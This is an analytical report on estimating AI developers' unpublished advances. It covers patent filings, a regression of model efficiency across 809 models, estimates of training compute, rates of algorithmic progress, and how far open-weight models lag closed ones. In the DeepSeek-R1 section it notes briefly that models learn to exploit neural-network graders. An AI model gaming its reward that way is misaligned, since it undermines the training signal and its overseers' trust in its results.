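PatentVest reviewed OpenAI's entire patent portfolio and concluded that the company patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. WIPO likewise describes the patents as covering product features rather than the design of OpenAI's basic models. OpenAI often files just before a launch. It applied to patent its Canvas writing tool three days before releasing it, and four of its video patents date from the day before it announced Sora, its video generator. The first filing date may therefore be a better guide to when a product launched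 than to when researchers made the discovery.

PatentVest's own summaries show exceptions to its rule, since at least ten of the 49 filings that OpenAI made itself deal mainly with training. One describes how to teach a model to operate a computer. A first model learns from a small set of labelled recordings to work out which clicks and keystrokes caused each change on the screen. It then labels a huge collection of ordinary internet videos, and a second model learns from those. Other filings cover the Whisper speech-recognition model, which learned from about 680,000 hours of audio, and a way to improve image generators by rewriting the captions on their training pictures. Several describe a model that tests the programs it writes and learns from the results.

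OpenAI had already published papers on some of the methods in these filings, including Whisper, so the filings reveal less hidden research than they might seem to. PatentVest notes that OpenAI's own publications are, in several cases, the closest earlier work to its patents.

The patents are more informative about how OpenAI runs its products. One application describes a model that produces private reasoning, uses it to write an answer and then discards it, while a cheaper model writes the summary that users see. Another uses reinforcement learning to teach a chatbot which facts about a user are worth remembering. OpenAI has also applied to patent a way to connect a processor to more memory than the usual distance limit allows, which suggests that it plans to design its own chips. These details could help a historian or a competitor, and a count of papers would probably miss them.

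Anthropic's portfolio contains much less. PatentVest counts about 17 patent families and says that Anthropic originally filed only one, on a model that operates software through its interface. It acquired the others, some of which began at IBM before Anthropic existed. The one it filed may also have come from elsewhere, since The Best Practice's podcast episode *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent (Claude + Adept + Amazon)* links it to Adept, a start-up that built similar systems.

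PatentVest found no OpenAI patents on the architecture of its language models, their initial training or the use of human feedback to shape their behaviour. Patents therefore don't supply the main details missing from the GPT-4 report. Some of these gaps are due to earlier publication rather than secrecy. OpenAI published its early work on human feedback and on how models improve with scale, and a company generally can't patent a method that has been public for more than a year. Other gaps could be due to the delay before patent applications are published. If OpenAI first applied to patent a new training method in May 2025, the application might not become public until November 2026.

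## Estimating unpublished advances from the efficiency of released models

A company can leave a training method unpublished, but once it sells the resulting model, outsiders can compare the model's performance with that of others released around the same time and trained with similar amounts of compute. If it performs better, the developer may know something that others don't. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge improves performance, even if outsiders can't tell what the developer knows.

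This approach roughly estimates the value of unpublished results, not their number. A company could become ten times as efficient through one important idea or a hundred small ones, and its models would look the same. But the value of the withheld results largely determines how misleading a paper count is, so even a rough estimate of it would be useful.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most direct attempt at this estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studying 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token.

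Test scores can't rise above 100%, so a straight line fits them badly. The team therefore converted each score into log-odds:

Y = ln(y ÷ (1 − y))

Here y is the score after a correction for random guessing. A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 80% becomes about 1.4. The team then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

C is training compute, and β measures how strongly performance rises with it. The period effect, δ, measures improvements over time that were shared across models in general. The developer effect, ν, measures how well a company's models perform after allowing for compute and release date. ε is the remainder for each model. Ten major developers have their own effects, and the team grouped the rest by size, with small developers as the baseline.

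The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to a model's log-odds. A model that scored 50% would reach about 69%. This provides an exchange rate between efficiency and compute. An effect of 0.789 from any other source is worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and in general the compute factor is

M = 10^(effect ÷ β)

For the last of the three periods, the effect is 0.692, which gives M = 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or about 7.5. Matching a typical model from late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are 19 or 20 months apart, so efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year.

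All of this shared progress appears between the first period and the second. The effect for the second period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, is 0.702, slightly higher than the effect for the third. The standard errors are too large to rule out continued progress, so these estimates don't show that developers stopped learning from one another as secrecy grew. A change in the kinds of models that people uploaded to the leaderboard could also produce this pattern.

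Differences between developers are larger. Nvidia and Microsoft come out about 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same company also vary a great deal. Mertens and colleagues find that, after accounting for compute, developer and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. These three factors together leave 47% of the variation in scores unexplained.

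### OpenAI's estimated advantage

OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.02, and 10^1.02 is about 10, so OpenAI appears to need a tenth of the compute a small developer would need for the same score. But the effect has a standard error of 0.692. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 2.16, so OpenAI could have been anywhere from five times less efficient than small developers to about 550 times more efficient.

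The same calculation for other companies gives these results:

| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2–19 |
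| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The ranges are only a guide because they hold β fixed, and β is uncertain. That uncertainty probably explains much of the difference in standard errors. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic train far larger models than small developers, and a slight error in β becomes a large one across that difference in size.

The standard errors also don't account for mistakes in the compute figures. For 16 models, mostly large closed ones, the team relied on parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. If a company's compute were overstated tenfold and β stayed the same, its compute factor would be ten times too low. The method is therefore least reliable for the companies that disclose least about their models, and their unpublished research is the most relevant here.

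The choice of models also affects the results. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers, the three highest developer effects belong to xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft falls to fourth. That would be consistent with closed developers knowing things about large models that others don't, but the ranking depends on the same unofficial figures. The coefficients also imply shared progress by a factor of about 51 for the larger models and less than 2 for the smaller ones, instead of 7.5.

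### How outsiders estimate compute and size

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers estimate training compute when developers don't report it. If they know a model's architecture and how much data it processed in training, they calculate the number of operations, counting only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts models.

If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is usually 30% to 50% in large training runs. OpenAI, for example, reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, this gives

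2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

Sometimes the best evidence of how much compute a model's training used is a remark about its cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range.

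When Epoch has none of this information, it can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to find how much compute a typical efficient model would need to match the score. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

Such estimates help in judging how large a model is, but they can't reveal a secret method. If a developer found a way to reach a given score with a tenth of the usual compute, the calculation would overestimate its model's compute tenfold and hide the advantage. Something similar happened in Epoch's test with DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train but had scores that implied 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch therefore warns researchers to exclude these figures from studies of how performance depends on compute.

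A model's price and speed are clues to its size, because a model with more active parameters does more computation per token and so usually costs more and generates text more slowly. tmychow notes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that Epoch has used both to approximate model sizes. Lockwood infers in *GPT 4.5* that the model's higher price probably reflects its size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

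Prices also depend on profit margins, competition and how efficiently a company serves its customers, so a model priced ten times as high could be much less than ten times as large. Even with an exact parameter count, the compute formula would still require the number of training tokens. Training the same model on twice as many tokens doubles the training compute without making the model slower or more expensive to run.

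Epoch's intended 90% range is a factor of three either way for estimates it labels "confident", ten for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the figure comes from second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Even a tenfold error would be as large as OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers.

### How much of the frontier's progress comes from scale?

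Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They calculate that scale explains 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last.

Those percentages depend on an arbitrary starting point, because some amount of compute has to count as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations. Starting at 10²¹ would lower the percentages to about 62% and 84%.

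The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. On these numbers, scale contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the developers added 0.3. The remaining −1.3 comes from the individual models, because Llama 2 70B was more efficient relative to other Meta models than GPT-4.5 was relative to other OpenAI models. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

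The result depends heavily on the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI didn't disclose. The dataset lists it as 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) operations, based on the unofficial estimates. That is eight times Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, which was 5 × 10²⁶. Grok-3, which xAI released in the same month as GPT-4.5, was the first model in Epoch's dataset to pass 10²⁶.

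The hardware evidence also suggests a much lower number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30% to 50% utilisation the training run would have used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 4 × 10²⁷ at the same utilisation would have taken 100,000 chips about two and a half to four years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that even GPT-5 would have needed only about 10²⁷ operations if OpenAI had continued to scale up each generation as it had before.

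Epoch AI also lists a specific figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, about one-sixtieth of the number in the regression. But Epoch appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores, so using it to measure efficiency would be circular, and the hardware range is better evidence.

The next table shows how much of the 2.5-point gain would be due to scale under each assumption. It keeps β at 0.789 and changes only GPT-4.5's compute.

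| Assumed compute for GPT-4.5 | Basis | Gain from scale | Everything else | Share from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Unofficial estimate in the regression | 2.9 | −0.4 | 115% |
| 7 × 10²⁶ | Top of the hardware range | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch's largest estimate for any model | 2.2 | 0.3 | 87% |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | Bottom of the hardware range | 1.7 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Apparently derived from benchmark scores | 1.5 | 1.0 | 59% |

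With 5 × 10²⁶, about 0.7 log-odds moves from scale to the other terms. Scale still explains two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gain across the hardware range, so the main conclusion still holds for this pair of models. But the net contribution of better methods is no longer negative. The remainder is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about twofold to 13-fold. A full correction would also have to re-estimate β, since the figures for other closed models may be inaccurate too.

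Mertens and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the analysis without the unofficial estimates. This left 793 models, of which DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 73.2%. They report that scale remained the dominant source of progress at the frontier. However, the four contributions (1.5 from scale, 0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developers and −0.7 from the individual models) add up to 1.2, not the 2.5 given in the table. That total is the same as in the main analysis, while the scores imply a gain of about 1.8.

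The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also looks wrong. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rerun's figure of 10^25.8 operations, or 6 × 10²⁵, matches a calculation that uses all the parameters. Counting only the active ones, as Epoch recommends, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. With that figure and the same β, scale would explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point gain, or roughly a quarter.

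The rerun therefore gives little support to the claim that scale dominates. If the team also counted inactive parameters for other DeepSeek models, the error could help explain why a company known for training models cheaply came last among the ten major developers. Yet a gain that doesn't come from scale may come from published methods. DeepSeek explains its methods in long technical reports, so its efficiency is poor evidence of secret research.

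### What the remainder can't separate

Mertens and colleagues use the phrase "secret sauce" for any lasting advantage of one developer over others at the same compute. Their examples include good datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models and engineering skill. Some of these may be secret, but the regression doesn't show which. A company that applied published methods unusually well would have the same developer effect as one that discovered something new.

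Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is especially likely to look like an unpublished advance because the usual compute figure covers the small model's training but not the teacher's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Synthetic data, which developers often generate with larger models, has a similar effect. Epoch cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what such data can do, and Microsoft is one of the two companies with the largest developer effects.

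Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model by a major developer to reach the 15% score that the team uses to track efficiency below the frontier. It needed one-fiftieth of the compute of the first such model, Google's Flan UL2. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into what was left. Minitron's recorded compute, 10^21.4 operations, would cover only about 100 billion training tokens for a model of its size. Much of its apparent efficiency comes from work already done on the larger model.

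Some developers may also tune their models for particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. This could have made the models better at mathematics or just better prepared for this kind of question, and the benchmark results don't show which.

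A company's apparent advantage can reverse with the choice of test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its general capability across many. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Researchers who used only one of these tests could mistake a company's priorities for a general lead in efficiency.

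Published methods that work better at scale can also give large developers an advantage that looks secret. In an experiment described in Epoch's review, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design for language models at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study behind this comparison, estimates that innovations with greater benefits at scale account for 91% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates to the 2025 compute frontier. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time in the benefit of compute, but their estimates were imprecise, and β differs a lot between small and large models (1.096 and 0.467).

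A secret that all the closed developers share is even harder to detect. They may come to share one because employees move between companies or because several teams make the same discovery independently. In a comparison among these companies, none would have an advantage from it, so the improvement would look like common progress. In the 809-model regression, open models have most of the influence on the period effects, so some of the gain might instead raise the developer effect of every closed company.

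The regression also assumes that each company's advantage stays constant. If OpenAI discovered a valuable method in 2024, part of the benefit would end up in the remainders for its individual models. This makes it hard to tell from these results when an unpublished advance occurred or whether companies are withholding more than they used to.

### Reasoning models

The analysis mostly leaves out reasoning models, the largest known change in method during these years. These models use additional computation to work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI introduced its first in September 2024. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including o1, because they couldn't measure the extra computation. Adding the ten back reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale was still the most important factor.

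By excluding reasoning models, the study leaves out the frontier towards the end of its period. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model in the regression, but Ho and colleagues estimate that o1 and o3 are more capable.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on later training could cut the initial training to $20 million and leave the later training unchanged. Epoch says the estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

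GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but performed better on many tasks. An analysis covering 2025 would therefore probably attribute more of OpenAI's progress to better methods. But these estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, so some of the gain in efficiency came from very expensive research.

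### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Other researchers have estimated how quickly efficiency improves across the field without separating shared methods from those of particular companies. Ho and colleagues start with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assign each model a capability, Cₘ, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, so that

score = σ(α × (Cₘ − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The same approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, although Epoch announced a move to a Bayesian version in November 2026 to improve its estimates of uncertainty (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the change).

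The team then relates capability to training compute, F:

Cₘ = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

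The central estimate is fivefold for the first Llama generation, fourfold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate. When they looked at the models with the highest b at any time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

This approach also relies on what developers disclose. Closed developers don't publish the compute behind whole families of models, so the estimated relationship between compute and capability is based entirely on data from Meta. The team tried to exclude distilled models from its main analysis, but companies often don't say which models they distilled. The team suspects that even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

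The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, the paper finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress at that score. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

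Each line rests on only a few models, so the results are erratic. The rate was about 30,000-fold a year at one score level and about twofold at the next. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause. There remained the concern that newer models are better prepared for the benchmarks.

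The speed of catch-up also doesn't measure a frontier developer's advantage. A small model may catch up quickly because its developer can learn from a larger model, copy a published method or know that the goal is achievable. The developer that first reached the capability had none of this help. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match old models therefore doesn't mean that frontier developers' methods become 60 times more efficient each year, let alone that the improvement is secret.

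Allowing for uncertainty brings the two estimates closer. Epoch AI's review of the evidence puts progress at about tenfold a year, including better data and later training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The 809-model regression puts shared progress at about 3.5-fold a year, which should be lower because it excludes improvements specific to particular developers and models. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating similar numbers as confirmation. It compares three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure quite different things. Two concern training efficiency, and the third concerns the cost of running models.

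Many such studies also assume that all companies have equally good methods at a given time. Epoch's review, whose author made that assumption in earlier work, calls it clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute, the analysis will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to scale and underestimate progress. If they use less compute, it will overestimate progress. The review cites an argument that one widely used estimate of the growth rate could be up to nine times too high.

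Missing data from closed developers makes this harder to correct. MIRI's main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch rates as confident or likely, so it omits o1. The author thinks o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including it would have lowered the starting compute for that score and made later progress look slower. The commenter, however, expected that omitting closed models would generally bias such estimates downwards. Neither could check without the companies' compute figures.

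## How quickly outsiders reproduce unpublished advances

The efficiency of a released model may suggest that its developer knows something valuable, but it doesn't show what that is. Outsiders sometimes work out the method later, or find another that works about as well, and publish it. Replication lag is the time between a closed developer first showing a capability and an outsider matching it with a documented method. When the lag is short, the advance enters the literature soon after the public sees it, although under someone else's name. An advance stays missing from the literature if nobody matches it, or if someone matches it without explaining how.

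### How a lag changes a count

Suppose closed developers have made 100 advances by year 0 and their total doubles every year. Outsiders eventually document every advance. In the third column below, outsiders always document an advance one year after it is made. In the last column, the lag starts at one year and grows by three months every year.

| Year | Advances made | Documented with a constant lag | Documented with a growing lag |
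|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 84 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 141 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 238 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |

With a constant lag, the documented total is always half the true one, but it also doubles every year. The count for year 4 is simply the right count for year 3. With the growing lag, the documented total takes 16 months to double instead of 12. In general, if the true total grows at a continuous rate g and the lag lengthens by ℓ years each year, the documented total grows at

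(1 − ℓ) × g

A shrinking lag makes ℓ negative and so exaggerates growth, because outsiders are clearing a backlog as well as keeping up with new advances.

These errors are small if the lag changes slowly. If the lag grew from three months to four over a year, that year's literature would cover 11 months of advances instead of 12. Advances that nobody ever documents are a bigger problem, because no later year's count includes them.

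### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best recent example, because one company showed the capability without the method and another soon published a method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September and reported that the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers.

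In the o1 announcement, OpenAI told rivals what kind of training had worked without giving enough detail to reproduce it. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, partly for safety and partly for what it called competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took the second reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

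DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and an account of its training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from people. They gave an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, questions with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the program rewarded those that reached the right answer in the required format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each response with the other 15:

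A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the response's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes similar responses more or less likely. Ignoring the reward for format, if four of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

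R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million responses in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final R1, DeepSeek trained a model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 more examples and applied reinforcement learning again. Guo and colleagues also explain that they didn't use a neural network to grade reasoning, either by its final answer or step by step, because models learn to exploit such graders.

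A competent rival could have built a similar system from this account, though it would still have needed a strong base model, training questions and chips. The January 2025 version of the paper gave the main idea, but much of the detail, including a breakdown of the training questions, came only in a later, longer version.

R1 didn't show outsiders how OpenAI had trained o1. They still didn't know its size, its training data, how OpenAI graded its responses or whether people had written examples of reasoning for it. Different methods can also reach similar scores. Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so the final scores alone wouldn't have shown which algorithm had produced which model. OpenAI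 might have used something close to DeepSeek's method, or something better that DeepSeek never found.

R1 was only partly a reaction to o1. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, so part of R1's method was already in the open literature, though few people could have known how much it would matter.

Even for this well-documented pair, the lag depends on which releases are compared and on which test. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but only about six weeks after the full o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but adds that it did not fully catch up. In Epoch AI's data, o1 has an ECI score of 142.8, and DeepSeek nearly matched it with the late May 2025 version of R1, which scored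 142.2 and came more than eight months after o1-preview.

Reasoning may also have been unusually easy to reproduce. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### How far open-weight models lag

The closest thing to a regular measure of replication is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This measure is imperfect because developers can release a model's weights without explaining how they trained it.

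In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. Epoch's October 2025 estimate, for the period from January 2023, was about three months. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. Open-weight models were also behind by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

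"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and they counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag would have lengthened to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on central scores Kimi was at least five months behind. Kimi's uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, however, so the more generous test can treat it as level with newer models. Noisy scores therefore shorten the measured lag. The change from three months to four is also weak evidence of a trend, since one average covers almost three years and the other covers five months.

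The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one area, cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, with five attempts per model at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

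The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of these tests, but the results do suggest that open models match closed ones sooner on separate skills than on long tasks.

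The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6. The analyst yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another combined index and found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. The best closed model then scored 60 on that index and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so an open model can be only a few months behind the first model to reach its level and still be well short of the frontier.

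Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer, longer estimates of the lag. One is for cyber capabilities, and the other is for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
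| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, combined index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | 6 and 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests, so this may not mean that open models have fallen further behind. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 hadn't matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly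 weaker than the most recent frontier models.

For several reasons, a developer can match a score quickly while the method behind it stays unpublished, so these lags may not apply to methods. If they did, secrecy would delay most advances by less than a year and distort a long series of paper counts only slightly.

### Why the measured lag may be too short

Once a closed model exists, a developer can match some of its abilities by distilling it (training on its outputs), without knowing how it was built or publishing the original method. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks. That would make sense if the model had learned mainly from examples that didn't cover those tasks.

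Distillation is hard to rule out even when a developer describes its training data. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the starting point for R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the final phase of that training. The OpenAI answers could have given R1 a better start, but they don't easily explain R1-Zero's large improvement afterwards, when its rewards depended on correct answers rather than imitation of another model.

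Employees who change companies can also spread unpublished techniques. If researchers who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic or OpenAI took such a technique with them, their new employer could catch up within months while the public learned nothing. The gap between the companies would shrink, but the replication lag would continue until somebody documented the method. Author lists can sometimes help to trace these moves. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* marks five contributors who had left the company. But a researcher who moves between two secretive companies may not appear on any paper.

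Benchmark tuning can make a model seem to have caught up when it hasn't. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in other languages. PortBench is private, so developers couldn't have trained for it. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

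CAISI's scores show how hard it is to separate tuning from real differences in skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, GPT-5.5 81.0% and Opus 4.8 87.1%. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 41.7%, 78.0% and 60.7%. Converting the scores to odds makes the two tests easier to compare. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which gives no sign that Z.ai tuned its model more than Anthropic did. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about 5 times on the private one. That could mean GLM-5.2 benefited from tuning, or that GPT-5.5 is especially good at rewriting programs.

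Private tests can also make the gap look too large. Testers may run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve degraded versions. *How far behind are open models* raises this as a possible bias. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

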